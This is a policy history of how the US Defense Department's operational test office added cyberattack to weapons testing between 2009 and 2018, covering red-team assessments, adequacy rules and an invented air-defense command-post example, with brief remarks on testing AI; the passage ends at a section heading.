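# How US weapons testing added cyberattack, and what that teaches about testing military AI

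## What weapons testing measured before cyberattack was added

The US Department of Defense (DoD, which has gone by the name Department of War since September 2025) tests whether a new aircraft, missile, vehicle or radio works, first as a piece of engineering and then in the hands of the troops who will take it to war. Testers fire the missile, drive the truck, and count what happens. Starting in 2009, the test organizations also began to test whether a weapon can carry out its mission while someone attacks its computers, which their methods had not been developed to measure. In the 2020s the Department added artificial intelligence to the same rules. In both cases it mostly used its existing test system instead of setting up a separate one. What happens to a new property added in this way depends largely on what the existing system could already measure, and how.

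### Two kinds of test and the people who run them

Developmental testing happens while engineers are still designing the weapon. The manufacturer and government engineers test components, then subsystems, then the whole weapon, on behalf of the program office, the team that manages the purchase. They want to find faults while they are cheap to fix, and to check that the weapon meets the contract's technical specifications.

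In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary soldiers, sailors or aircrew try to do their job with a near-final version of the system, in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. A radio that meets every specification for range and power can still fail if its operators cannot work the switches in winter gloves. Traditionally, in the Department of the Air Force (DAF), a system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes is cleared for use in the field, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023).

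Each service has an operational test agency that reports to the service's chief, not to the program office. The Army has its Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy its Operational Test and Evaluation Force, and the Air Force its Operational Test and Evaluation Center. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how two offices under the Secretary of Defense divide oversight of testing. The research and engineering office oversees developmental testing, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, here the operational test office) oversees operational testing in all the services.

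Congress created the operational test office in 1983. According to a letter to the Secretary that Senator Warren's office (2026) published, the scandals behind the vote included M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, that failed in tests. Congress responded with an office whose Director and staff, under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code (the federal law on the armed forces), are independent of every official responsible for buying weapons. The President appoints the Director from civilian life, and the Director may give the Secretary views directly, without anyone else's approval. The law also bars the Department from giving the Director any responsibility for developmental testing beyond advice, so the office does not have to judge its own work.

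The Director must approve the plan for a major program's operational test in writing, including its funding, before the test may begin. Afterwards the Director reports to the Secretary and to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Until that report arrives, the Department may not go beyond low-rate production, the small first batch that usually supplies the vehicles or missiles for the test. But *Title 10* lifts this limit once the report arrives, even if the Director has concluded that the weapon does not work. Congress also bars the manufacturer's employees from the test, except in jobs they would do in war, and does not accept an assessment that rests only on computer models, simulations or design documents.

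The program office writes a master plan that sets the thresholds the weapon has to reach, the criteria for judging it and the decisions that depend on the results. For each operational test, the service's test agency then writes a detailed plan covering the conditions, the order of events, the targets and enemy forces, the data to collect and the known limitations. The Director approves both plans for programs on the Director's oversight list. Under the Department's instruction, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Director normally has to agree to later changes as well, and if testers lose required data, the test is incomplete unless the Director waives the requirement.

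The office oversees much less than it did two years ago. In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop any function that the law did not require. In its second report titled *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO counted 265 programs on the oversight list in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Authorized civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Staff told GAO that they now had more programs to follow, programs outside their expertise, or both. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Warren's office said that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. Those reports contain much of what the public knows about the results of cyber testing. The Project On Government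 Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, keeps an archive of them.

### Effective, suitable, survivable

Operational testers judge a system's effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Operational effectiveness, in the definition DoD adopted in 2024, is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Because the definition is about the unit, an excellent sensor that confuses its crew may count as ineffective. Operational suitability is the degree to which troops can keep the system working in the field, and it covers reliability, maintenance, safety, training, supply and much else. Survivability concerns enemy action, and testers divide it into susceptibility (whether the enemy can find and engage the system), vulnerability (what a hit does) and recoverability (how soon the crew can resume the mission). The 2024 wording lists cyberattack among the threats a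 system may have to survive, but when the office began its work, survivability mostly meant withstanding bullets, blast and jamming.

Truck reliability is an example of a conventional property that testers measure. The figures here are invented. Suppose the Army requires a truck to average at least 600 miles between failures serious enough to stop a mission. The Army puts this requirement in writing before testing begins. The test trucks must represent the ones the Army will buy, which for DoD means using the same parts, tools and manufacturing processes as closely as possible. If the maker changes the gearbox halfway through the test, the miles before and after the change are effectively from two different trucks. Soldiers drive several trucks over roads and open country in proportions that match the expected use, and officials decide which breakdowns count.

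Suppose the trucks cover 24,000 miles and suffer 30 such failures. The estimate is 24,000 divided by 30, or 800 miles between failures, which is above the required 600. Luck could have produced that figure, so the analysts calculate an 80 percent confidence interval around it. If failures arrive at a steady rate, the interval for T miles and r failures runs from 2T/χ²(0.9, 2r+2) to 2T/χ²(0.1, 2r), where χ²(p, k) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom falls with probability p. For these trucks, that is roughly 630 to 1,030 miles. Intervals calculated this way contain the true figure in about four tests out of five. Since this whole interval lies above 600, the truck passes with some confidence.

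If the test were half as long, with 12,000 miles and 15 failures, the estimate would still be 800 miles between failures, but the uncertainty range would widen to about 560 to 1,170 miles. The testers could no longer rule out that the truck falls short of the requirement, though more driving would settle whether it does.

All of this assumes that the truck has a true failure rate in given conditions, and that the rate doesn't change while testers measure it. The assumption is so natural that truck testers rarely need to state it.

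### Enemies on the test range

Testers were recreating enemy threats long before they added cyberattack. To test an air-defense missile, they fly a target that behaves like a hostile aircraft. They check that a radio works near a jammer. In live-fire tests, which Congress requires before full-scale production of major systems, engineers load a vehicle as it would be for combat, then shoot at it with the munitions it is likely to face.

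Real enemy equipment is hard to get, so testers often use surrogates that imitate it. They base these on what intelligence agencies know about the original, and the DoD instruction puts an intelligence representative on each program's test team. Surrogates work because the threat can be described. Once analysts know a jammer's frequency, power and range, a surrogate with the same figures poses the same problem in every test. Testers can run the radio against it thirty times, count the messages that get through, and treat the result much as they treated the truck's.

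Opposing troops in a field exercise improvise, for example by taking another route or waiting for dark, but they use equipment whose limits the testers already know.

A cyberattacker is harder to imitate. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2018) describes how an attacker usually starts by studying the system for weaknesses, perhaps including one its owner has never noticed. The attacker then gets in by the easiest route, gains more access step by step, and may wait for a good time to do damage. An attacker who meets a barrier usually changes method. If a firewall blocks traffic from one country, the attacker can make the traffic appear to come from another, or hide malicious software in an email and wait for somebody to open it. Because the attacker builds the attack from the target's flaws while carrying it out, intelligence analysts can't specify its range and power in advance.

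Resistance to such an attack is an adversary-dependent property, meaning that its measured value depends on the attacker's skill, knowledge, access and time. For example, one test team whose report GAO reviewed guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. That result depended on the team as well as the password. A defense test official told the auditors that the time a team needs to break a password is not a useful metric, because a determined adversary could spend months or years on a system, and on that scale the difference between a few hours and a few days matters little. If soldiers drive the truck twice as far, the error band narrows around the same failure rate, but an attacker given twice as long may get a different result altogether.

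Artificial intelligence adds data-dependent properties, whose measured value depends on the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. In another invented example, software that picks out vehicles in aerial photographs finds 95 in 100 when the pictures resemble its training pictures, but 60 in 100 over snow, because its training pictures contained no snow. This drop happens without any attack. The National Academies regard it as certain that AI models in the field will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways that nobody anticipated. Engineers know that a truck does worse in mud than on asphalt and can include mud in the test plan, but with a trained model it is often unclear beforehand which differences will matter. The two kinds of property can also overlap, since an attacker may tamper with the data.

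### Security by checklist

The Department already assessed computer security by checking systems against a list of security controls, without attacking them. A control is a safeguard such as a firewall, encryption, or role-based access, which lets users reach only the information their job requires. After reviewers checked which controls a system had, an authorizing official weighed the remaining risk and decided whether to let the system connect and run, a decision known as an authorization to operate. In 2014 the Department replaced its older certification process with the Risk Management Framework, which still centers on a set of controls and an official's approval. Its six steps are to categorize the system, select the controls, implement them, assess them, authorize the system, and monitor the controls afterwards.

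Checking a system against a list of required controls is useful, because the controls are worth having and reviewers can check far more systems this way than teams of skilled attackers could visit. But a system can pass and still be easy to break into. GAO describes a weapon system that had role-based access but did not encrypt its internal communications, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password as they crossed the network and log in with them. A reviewer who recorded that the system had role-based access would have been correct. Attackers look for whatever the rules fail to cover, and they can combine several weaknesses that seem minor on their own into a serious attack. A list of controls also doesn't show whether the operators would notice an intruder, or whether they could finish the mission with half their screens dark.

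Officials at one defense agency told GAO they were confident that their systems were secure. They could not point to test results and instead cited the controls they had implemented as evidence. Other officials said that controls are necessary but not sufficient, and that penetration tests, in which a team tries to break in, provide better evidence than compliance paperwork. Most weapons had been through little penetration testing or compliance work. Officials said in 2018 that the Department had had cybersecurity policies for decades but had begun applying them to weapon systems only in the previous few years.

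## 2009 to 2014: how attack became part of operational testing

Warnings about attacks on military computers are much older than the tests. The earliest on a list that GAO compiled in 2018 dates from 1991, when the National Research Council wrote that society was becoming more vulnerable to poor design, accidents and attacks as computers spread into physical machinery and connected to one another. In 1996 GAO reported that attackers had seized control of entire defense systems, many of which supported critical functions such as weapons. In 2004 it pointed out that a military network built on internet protocols would share the internet's weaknesses, so attackers with little skill could do a great deal of damage. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, raised the matter in 2007 and again in January 2013, when it warned that any device with a processor,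 storage or software, including American weapons, was a possible point of attack.

In these years the Department worked on computer security mainly for its networks and for office systems such as accounting. Test officials told GAO that many people in the Department did not believe cybersecurity applied to weapons. Several program officials thought weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct connection to the internet. But an attacker may also be able to get in through radio and radar receivers, which take in signals from outside.

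The process for buying weapons also did not take these warnings into account. The Department starts by listing the capabilities a weapon must have. The most important of these, the key performance parameters, drive the design and are the standard used to judge it at later reviews. Until 2015, the Department's main requirements policy did not call for programs to include cyber survivability among these parameters. Nor did the Department consider cybersecurity when it first compared alternative designs, according to Joint Staff officials. A contract could therefore include no money for acting on the warnings, even if the engineers agreed with all of them.

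### Information assurance

The operational test office, DOT&E, issued a policy on testing "information assurance" in November 1999, in a memorandum cited by a DoD paper on whether computer systems can exchange data. Information assurance was the Department's name for protecting information and the systems that carry it, until "cybersecurity" replaced it around 2013. In fiscal year 2004, DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises* described an update to the policy as being in final coordination, and two years later DOT&E's *Information Assurance* still did. In both years, the office chose a dozen weapons and other programs for a closer review of their plans to evaluate information assurance.

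Much more was happening in military exercises. In its appropriations bill for fiscal 2003, Congress directed the commands and services to evaluate information assurance realistically during major exercises, and by 2004 the Department had planned to spend $156 million on this through fiscal 2009. The test agencies formed "blue teams" to look for weaknesses, "green teams" to help fix them and "red teams" to attack during the exercise. DOT&E reported in 2004 that every blue and red team had found vulnerabilities, most of them basic, such as unprotected servers. These exercises tested networks and the people who ran them, but were not used to decide whether a new weapon was ready for production. The rules also usually kept red teams from doing anything that would disrupt the training, as DOT&E complained in 2006. Still, the test agencies gained practice with red teams, and DOT&E planned to use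 the exercise measures in testing new systems too.

The update came out on January 21, 2009. Earlier testing had concentrated on whether a system kept intruders out. The new procedures put more emphasis on whether anyone detected an attack, how they reacted, and whether they could restore what they had lost. This matters for weapons because a crew that notices an intruder and recovers quickly may still complete its mission. *Information Assurance*, a chapter in the office's annual report for fiscal 2009, names programs that had begun to use the procedures in their test planning, including the Patriot PAC-3 missile, the F-15E fighter, the MQ-9 drone and the aircraft carrier CVN-78. The office was therefore already applying the policy to weapons as well as to office computers.

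*Information Assurance Policy Cross Walk Out Brief* (Christensen, May and colleagues, 2010) laid out the procedure's six steps for a working group on the Department's overlapping security rules. Testers first checked whether the procedure covered the program. They then reviewed how critical the system was, how sensitive its information was and which security controls it needed, and assessed the risk. Next they looked for vulnerabilities under operational conditions and evaluated how well the system and its defenders could protect, detect, react and restore. The last step covered continuity of operations, or whether work could continue after a serious disruption. Less critical systems that handled only public information could leave the process early.

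Some programs wrongly took the memorandum to mean that the security tests had to happen during the initial operational test, the main one before full production. In November 2010 the office's Director, J. Michael Gilmore, corrected them. DOT&E's *Clarification of Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information Assurance* (2010) told them to test as early as possible once the system was running on its operational network. A program could also reuse a penetration test from the past year, even one that another organization had run, if the records showed which threat the team had imitated and whether the test was adequate. This saved money and left more time for repairs. But software can change a good deal in a year, so an old test may not reflect the security of the current version.

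Gilmore expected every program on the oversight list that exchanged information to follow the 2009 procedures. The test agencies "should consider" adopting them for similar programs off the list. The master plan had to specify what red team the penetration test needed and what threat the team would imitate. If the system shared a network with more critical or sensitive systems, the imitated attacker had to match the level of those systems. But the memorandum described all of this as guidelines, and Gilmore promised to consider departures case by case.

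### What changed in August 2014

On August 1, 2014, Gilmore replaced the six steps with two stages. Testers first examine the system openly, then attack it while its users carry out a mission. DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) starts by comparing the cyber threat to missiles, artillery, aircraft and electronic warfare, which operational tests had represented for decades. For systems on the oversight list, the test agencies now had to include cyber threats "with the same rigor as other threats."

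The 2014 memorandum also changed the stated purpose of the test, from verifying that protective measures worked, as in 2010, to finding out whether a unit equipped with the system could support its missions. Showing that a system had a good firewall was therefore no longer enough. The change was partly in wording, since Christensen and colleagues had already described the six steps as a check on whether security supported the mission. But the new text focused on the unit and its mission, as the definition of operational effectiveness does for everything else a weapon has to do.

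The procedures also left programs less room to argue that the rules did not apply to them. DOT&E explicitly named weapon systems and required cyber testing for any listed system that could send or receive digital information, even through a USB stick. Both stages of testing applied to anything with a two-way connection to an outside network, even an indirect one, which answered the argument that a weapon was safe because it was not on the internet. A program could not substitute its authorization to operate for the test, because the test was independent of certification. DOT&E would judge a cyber test's adequacy by whether it had followed the procedures.

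Officials whom GAO interviewed in 2017 and 2018 recalled a general lack of emphasis on weapon cybersecurity until around 2014, and test officials said that cyber assessments had been rarer before then. The memorandum probably had a good deal to do with the change, but the Department had also issued new instructions on cybersecurity and the Risk Management Framework in March 2014, and the Defense Science Board's warning was still recent. The officials were giving an approximate date from memory, and their recollections are too imprecise to separate the memorandum's effect from the rest.

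### The dispute over testing without a requirement

The operational test office and the services' test agencies told GAO that program offices tried to avoid cyber assessments before about 2014. According to the testers, program offices thought their programs should not be evaluated on cybersecurity because they had no cybersecurity requirements. Joint Staff officials and some program officials confirmed that many weapons had begun development without any high-level cyber requirement.

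The programs had a reasonable case. The Army in the truck example put its 600 miles in writing before the test, so the maker knew what to build and no one could change the requirement later. A program without a cyber requirement had no such figure. Its manager might not have budgeted for security work, and a bad result late in development could mean delay and redesign over something the customer never requested. Christensen and colleagues found that contracts often omitted important security requirements. They also found that the Department's policies were unclear about computers built into platforms such as ships and aircraft, so a manager could have been unsure which rules applied.

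Another, deeper objection, which the programs may or may not have raised, is that resistance depends on the attacker. It is hard to say what passing would mean unless people have agreed beforehand which attacker the system must withstand.

But operational testing imitates combat, including what the enemy does, and had never been only a check against the requirements. *TEMP Guide 2.1* (2013), a guide to writing master plans, tells planners to derive the main questions of an operational test from doctrine and validated threat assessments as well as requirements documents. Testers could therefore include a threat that intelligence agencies expected, even if the requirements did not mention it. It would be odd for a program to ask testers to leave out enemy jamming because its contract did not mention it, and by 2009 network intrusion was just as much a part of the expected environment.

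Testers had lacked a standard for judging the effect of a cyberattack, and in 2014 DOT&E told them to use the performance measures they already had for the system. Suppose a radio network has to deliver 90 percent of its messages within a minute, and it delivers 95 percent in an ordinary test but 60 percent with an attacker inside it. The testers can then report that the network fell short of a requirement the program accepted years earlier, even though that requirement isn't about cybersecurity.

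That answers most of the programs' objection, but the 60 percent still depends on who attacked. The 2014 rules required the team to imitate a threat that intelligence agencies had validated, which determined the kind of enemy but not exactly how skilled it was. A test result also doesn't fund repairs or oblige the manufacturer to make them. For that, programs needed their own cyber requirements, which the Department began to add in 2015.

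### Adequacy as the means of enforcement

The operational test office controlled the test plans, so it did not have to persuade every program. DOT&E's memorandum *Reporting of Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Results* (2010) lists setting policies and procedures for operational tests among the Director's legal duties. The Director could decide, without a new statute, that an adequate test needed an attacker. A program that refused one risked having no approved test plan, which would block its operational test and full production.

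The documents mostly suggest that DOT&E added cyberattack to operational testing under its existing authority. Gilmore (2012), in *DOT&E TEMP Guidebook*, added information assurance to the template for test and evaluation master plans and told programs to include cyber threats when they described the enemy. The template's cover page has a line for the Director's signature. When DOT&E tied test adequacy to the cyber procedures in 2014, it cited its own earlier memoranda and Department instructions, but no new law. By contrast, its *Modification of Systems Subject to Survivability Testing Oversight* (2009), written after Congress had changed the office's mandate, refers to a section of that year's defense authorization act.

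But the Director could already approve or reject test plans when the office issued its 1999 policy, and the 2009 procedures relied on the same authority, so that authority does not explain why the change came in 2014. According to the testers, programs kept avoiding cyber assessments for about five years after the 2009 procedures. The difference in 2014 was that the Director had stated in writing that a test's adequacy would depend on its cyber testing, and the rest of the Department was moving in the same direction. The memoranda do not show how often he rejected a plan for this reason. Congress probably helped too, because the exercises it ordered gave the test agencies experience with red teams before the office began requiring them in weapons tests.

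The office could encourage programs that were not on the oversight list, but not compel them. "Encourage" was its word in 2014, hardly stronger than "should consider" in 2010. According to DoD's *Defense Acquisition Guidebook*, the office and its counterpart for developmental testing drew up the list together and could add a program of any size at any time, for example because it was technically complex or Congress was interested in it. Every addition meant more plans to review. But many officials told GAO that sharing a network with less protected systems puts a weapon at risk, so leaving a small program off the list could also expose a large one.

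The office also became involved late, after engineers had settled most of each weapon's design. GAO concluded that the Department probably had an entire generation of weapons designed without adequate attention to cybersecurity, and that adding it late is harder and more expensive. Even a bad result did not block full production once the Director had reported.

The 2014 memorandum was also somewhat inconsistent about what made a test "adequate." DOT&E says in one passage that an adequate test gathers enough data to identify all significant vulnerabilities, and in another that it will judge adequacy by whether the test followed the procedures. The office can check the procedures by reading the plan and the report, but nobody can check that the team found every significant vulnerability, because the data would not show the ones it missed. A test can therefore count as adequate even if the team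 missed a flaw that a better attacker would have used.

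## From 2014: the two-stage cyber test in operational testing

DOT&E judges a cyber test largely by whether testers followed its procedures, so much of what a result can mean depends on those procedures. The two stages are an open examination, which DOT&E calls the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment (here the cooperative assessment), and an attack during a mission, which it calls the adversarial assessment. The Department has rewritten the rules more than once since August 2014 but has kept both stages.

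In both stages, testers examine people and procedures as well as equipment. In its 2014 memorandum, DOT&E counted operators, maintainers, training and written procedures as part of the system, and administrators and network defenders as part of its environment.

### The cooperative assessment

The service's operational test agency leads this stage and is responsible for the results, even when it borrows specialists to do the work. According to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020), the program office should hand over network diagrams, user manuals, training material, technical specifications and the results of earlier tests. The equipment tested has to represent what the troops will get. The people who will use it and the administrators who look after its computers take part in the test.

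The team reads the documents, inspects the equipment for problems such as exposed data ports, and interviews the staff about how they actually work. Automated scanners compare the software on each machine with catalogs of known flaws. Scanners can report flaws that an intruder couldn't use, so the team also tries to exploit the flaws it finds to learn which ones would let an intruder in or give them more access.

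DOT&E's *Cybersecurity Operational Test and Evaluation Priorities and Improvements* (2016) tightened this routine. Every device belongs in the test unless the plan gives a safety or operational reason for leaving it out. Testers have to check that all the components are present and switched on, and report any undocumented device as a finding. The operators' behavior and passwords are always in scope.

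For each attempt to break in or gain more access, the 2014 rules required the team to record the technique, the starting point, the time it took, whether it worked and how difficult it was. DOT&E defined a low-difficulty technique as one that a person without formal training or material support could use. A medium-difficulty technique required some of both, and a high-difficulty one required state-of-the-art training and ample support, such as a government can provide. For passwords, the team had to record how many it tried to crack, how many it cracked, what access each one gave and why it was weak.

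How well a system resists attack depends on the attacker. The difficulty grades partly address this by giving the test agency a list of what different kinds of attacker could do, rather than a single figure for security. The team's successes are better evidence than its failures. If the team got in with a low-difficulty technique, an untrained attacker could probably do the same, but if it found no such technique, one may still exist.

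Findings from the cooperative stage also stand in for an enemy's reconnaissance, which can last much longer than any test. In 2014 DOT&E let the adversarial team use these findings when the team had too little opportunity to do its own reconnaissance, or when it might otherwise leave out a critical vulnerability. By 2018, when DOT&E issued *Cybersecurity OT&E*, a guide to writing the cybersecurity part of a program's master plan, supplying reconnaissance had become a regular purpose of the cooperative stage.

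An enemy without the program's own network diagrams may still, with patience, collect much of the same information elsewhere. In 2016 DOT&E urged testers to search maintenance documents and other published sources for passwords and weaknesses before a test.

### Repairs between the stages

DOT&E wants enough time between the stages for the program to fix what the cooperative team found, but not so much that the findings go out of date. Cyber testers plan for these changes, whereas the truck testers in the earlier example could not change the gearbox halfway through without spoiling their data. If the program left a known vulnerability open, the attackers would probably just use that, and the testers would learn little about the other defenses.

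The drawback is that testers examine a slightly different system in each stage. A repair can fail or create a new weakness, and the cooperative findings will not show it. Under the 2016 memorandum, testers therefore report every confirmed vulnerability, including those the program has already corrected, and the test agency must send DOT&E all its data within 60 days of the end of the test. DOT&E can then see what was wrong both before and after the repairs.

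### The adversarial assessment

In the adversarial assessment, a cyber red team tries to stop the users from completing their mission. In 2014 DOT&E wanted the team to be certified by the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. Under the current rules, the team needs this certification if the test runs on the Department's own networks, and certified teams are scarce.

Before the attack, everyone involved agrees on rules of engagement, and within those rules the team works without a script. The Department of Defense's 2020 guidebook lists typical conditions for adversarial tests during development, and most of them would make sense in an operational test too. Lawyers settle what the team may do on classified networks. Someone with the authority must approve any destructive testing, and the network's owner sets limits. The parties agree on who will restore the system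 afterwards. A "trusted agent," who knows about the attack in advance, watches it and can halt it.

Strict rules can make a weapon look safer than it is. According to the guidebook, a test setup that is hard to restore leads to tighter rules and a less thorough test. If attacking the live system is too dangerous, testers may use a cyber range, which is a closed network built for such work, or a simulation, provided DOT&E approves it as realistic enough.

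The team has to imitate an enemy that intelligence agencies have validated. By 2018 DOT&E considered an advanced cyber threat appropriate for all systems, not only the most critical ones. The current manual, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), requires test agencies to represent the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. These may differ a good deal for a cyberattack, since the most likely attack could use a stolen password while the most dangerous could be one that only a few governments can carry out.

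Results also depend on where the attacker starts. Testers commonly distinguish an insider, who already has an account on the system, from a near-sider, who can reach the equipment but has no account, and a remote attacker, who has neither. An insider gaining control in an hour is a different finding from a remote attacker doing so. The 2024 manual lists similar starting conditions and requires testers to try all that apply. The list covers an attacker with neither physical nor virtual access, one with both, and one with virtual access only. It omits the near-sider, who has physical access only, but the Department of Defense also tells testers to give cyber teams freedom to explore, so a team can still try that position.

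Test agencies often give the team a login at the start. DOT&E justified this in 2016 by citing years of testing, which had shown that a dedicated attacker with enough time can get in using somebody's credentials. A team that spends the whole test hunting for a password will not find out what an intruder could do with one. DOT&E also offered an alternative, a longer test in which the team finds its own credentials. When the team starts with a login, the testers learn more about the inside of the system but less about how hard it is to get in.

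DOT&E also told red teams to use their least detectable methods first and their most obvious ones last. An obvious attack at the start would put the defenders on alert, and they might then catch subtler intrusions that they would normally miss. Gradually becoming easier to detect lets the team find out roughly how obvious an intruder has to be before somebody notices. The team should also do more than work through the findings from the cooperative stage, because DOT&E wants the adversarial stage to leave room for discovering new ways in.

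Meanwhile, users do their ordinary work on a network with realistic traffic. Local administrators and the outside organizations that defend the wider network take part in the roles they would have in the field. Testers have to assess how much the defenders knew about the attack beforehand, because people who expect an intruder look harder.

When the team can't safely carry out an attack, or can't get in at all, testers can still see how the crew would respond by using a white card, a simulated event such as telling an operator that a server has failed. DOT&E wanted testers to use white cards only when necessary. A white card can show whether the crew knows how to restore a server, but it isn't evidence that an enemy could have brought the server down.

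### What the testers record

Testers record what the attackers tried and whether it worked, how long the defenders took to detect each intrusion and to contain it, and how long the crew took to restore what it had lost. They also record the mission effect, which is how the attack affected the users' ability to complete their task. Where possible, they measure this as a drop in the performance figures that the test already uses. If an attack is too dangerous or impractical to carry out, independent experts judge whether its effect would be minor, major or severe. Their judgment is weaker evidence because it depends on how well they can imagine an attack that did not take place.

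The 2024 manual calls for more detailed records. The red team logs each command and its time, the tools it used, the machines it attacked and any access it gained, for both failed and successful attempts. Testers also record false alarms and any harm the defenders themselves did to the mission. For example, disconnecting a whole network to remove one intruder may disrupt the users' work more than the attack would have.

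### A default password in a command post

The following example is invented. An air defense command post combines tracks from several radars into one picture of the sky and sends firing orders to missile launchers. It has no internet connection, but on most days a maintainer plugs in a laptop to read fault reports and load software. The laptop gets its updates from a depot network. DOT&E's 2018 guidance gives a maintenance laptop as an example of an indirect external connection.

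In the cooperative assessment, the team notices that the maintenance manual includes the manufacturer's default administrator password. The password works on all three of these laptops in the unit. The team records that the flaw is a default password and that exploiting it is easy and takes less than a minute. It then finds that an administrator on the laptop can shut down the program that draws the air picture. The flaw looks serious, but nobody has yet measured how it would affect a battle.

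The program office changes the passwords, which takes ten minutes. A week before the adversarial assessment, a routine software update from the manufacturer restores the factory password, and nobody checks the passwords afterward.

In the adversarial assessment, the unit defends a port against ten simulated raids of six cruise missiles each. A red team member plays a near-sider, in this case a contractor who can enter the maintenance tent but has no account. He logs in with the old password and prepares a way to shut down the air picture at chosen moments. The screens go blank during three of the raids. The crew needs four minutes to switch to the backup, but a firing order is useful for only about two minutes in each raid.

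| What testers record | Entry for the command post |
|---|---|
| Protection | Near-sider start; login at low difficulty, shutdown of the air picture at medium difficulty; both succeed |
| Detection | Crew sees the blank screens at once but suspects a fault; defenders recognize an intruder five hours after the login |
| Response | Maintainers unplug the laptop 20 minutes after that |
| Recovery | Four minutes to reach the backup each time; two hours to restore the main system |
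| Mission effect | Timely firing orders against 39 of 60 missiles, compared with 57 of 60 without an attack |

Years earlier, the program had accepted a requirement that the command post send a timely order against at least 90 percent of the missiles. The post does this for 95 percent of them in the test without a cyberattack and 65 percent in the test with one. The test agency reports that a unit with this command post cannot reliably defend the port if a moderately skilled enemy can reach a maintenance laptop. This finding counts against the post's effectiveness as well as its survivability.

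Suppose the unit had instead been guarding an inland depot against slow reconnaissance drones, which its radars can see 25 minutes before they arrive. The red team uses the same password and blanks the screens for the same four minutes, three times. The crew switches to the backup with plenty of time left and sends timely orders against 56 of 60 drones, or 93 percent. That meets the requirement, and the testers call the mission effect minor. The vulnerability is identical, and a scanner would give it the same severity score in both places. The program should still fix it, since the unit might move to the port next month.

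The 65 percent is less reliable than the truck's 800 miles between failures. Of the 21 missiles that the post missed, 18 came in the three raids that the team chose to disrupt, so those misses are not independent. If the team had disrupted only one raid and the crew had still missed three other missiles, the figure would have been 85 percent. With five disrupted raids, it would have been 45 percent. Running more raids would not settle which figure is right, because an enemy also chooses how often to strike. But the test did show that such an attack can stop the unit from defending the port, since one successful attack is enough to establish that.

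### Fraud and new software releases

Performance figures like these can miss an attack on a business system. If a thief changes a supplier's bank details in a payment system, the system may still pay every invoice on time but send that supplier's money to the thief. DOT&E therefore added a separate test for cyber-enabled fraud, the Cyber Economic Vulnerability Assessment, in January 2015. It covers systems that manage money or financial and business activities.

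In its 2018 guidance, DOT&E told programs to name a cyber team and an accounting firm for this test, along with experts who know the system and the economic activity it supports. They analyze how somebody could profit from the system and judge what the mission would lose. Under the 2024 manual, testers work from a defined set of economic attack scenarios and record any resulting fraud, embezzlement or significant loss. The manual incorporates the 2015 memorandum, so the general rules on survivability testing now cover fraud.

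Frequent software updates also complicate testing, because the version that the red team attacked may be in use for only a few months. In 2014 DOT&E had test agencies assess the risk of each new delivery, based on what had changed, the known vulnerabilities and earlier results, and then propose how much cyber testing it needed. An update that changes a few map symbols might need only a scan, while a new data link might need both stages again. For the command post, the test agency would have had to check whether the update affected the passwords.

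The Department of Defense now has programs repeat cooperative tests and regression tests for later acquisition decisions. Regression tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Whether a program also repeats adversarial tests depends on its acquisition process. Programs can reuse an approved plan for regression tests, and automated software checks need no test plan.

Robert Behler, DOT&E's Director in 2018, wanted to automate much of this testing. He told Federal News Network that the goal was "building software at night and testing it during the day." He expected there would never be enough people to test software-defined weapons by hand. Automated scans can run on every release and catch a factory password that has come back. They don't show whether a crew would notice an intruder, so they can't replace the adversarial assessment.

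### The revision of April 2018

On April 3, 2018, DOT&E replaced the 2014 memorandum with a new one, partly to consolidate existing guidance. The new memorandum incorporated the 2016 priorities, the fraud assessment, the certification rules for red teams and a Joint Staff guide on cyber survivability, and it added the missile defense test agency to the addressees. Testers now sorted their results under preventing, mitigating and recovering from attacks, instead of protecting, detecting, reacting and restoring. This mostly changed the labels, since detection and reaction both went under mitigation.

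More importantly, DOT&E dropped the compliance list. In 2014 the cooperative team had to verify a minimum set of security controls, including that no default passwords remained. Behler told Federal News Network that he did not want testers to think a system could do its mission just because they had checked all the boxes. His reasoning fits the purpose of the test, but checking the old list would have caught the command post's password directly. Reviewers still look at controls when deciding whether to authorize a system to operate, and the cooperative team still checks who can access what, so the loss is probably small if both do their work.

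Testers also had to look at where a weapon's computer components came from. A main contractor may have good security while a small supplier does not, and Behler thought suppliers could be the "soft underbelly" of a weapon's cybersecurity. The attention to how a system performs after a successful attack was mostly a change of emphasis, although Federal News Network also presented it as new. DOT&E had already required testers in 2014 to measure restoration times and mission effects.

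The revision also let programs draw on several events for each stage, including tests during development, as long as the events together supplied all the required data. DOT&E still had to approve any important difference between the tested system and the one the troops would receive. Spreading a stage over several events saves money, but the program may never have the whole system, its users and its defenders in one place. DOT&E kept the requirement for representative users, defenders and missions in the adversarial assessment.

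DOT&E also gave adherence to the procedures less weight in judging whether a test was adequate. In 2014 it wrote that it would determine adequacy by adherence. In the 2018 text that Inside Defense published, DOT&E wrote that it "will consider adherence" when it assesses adequacy. This gave the Director more room to accept a test that departed from the procedures, or to reject one that followed every step but revealed little.

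### Cyber in the general survivability rules

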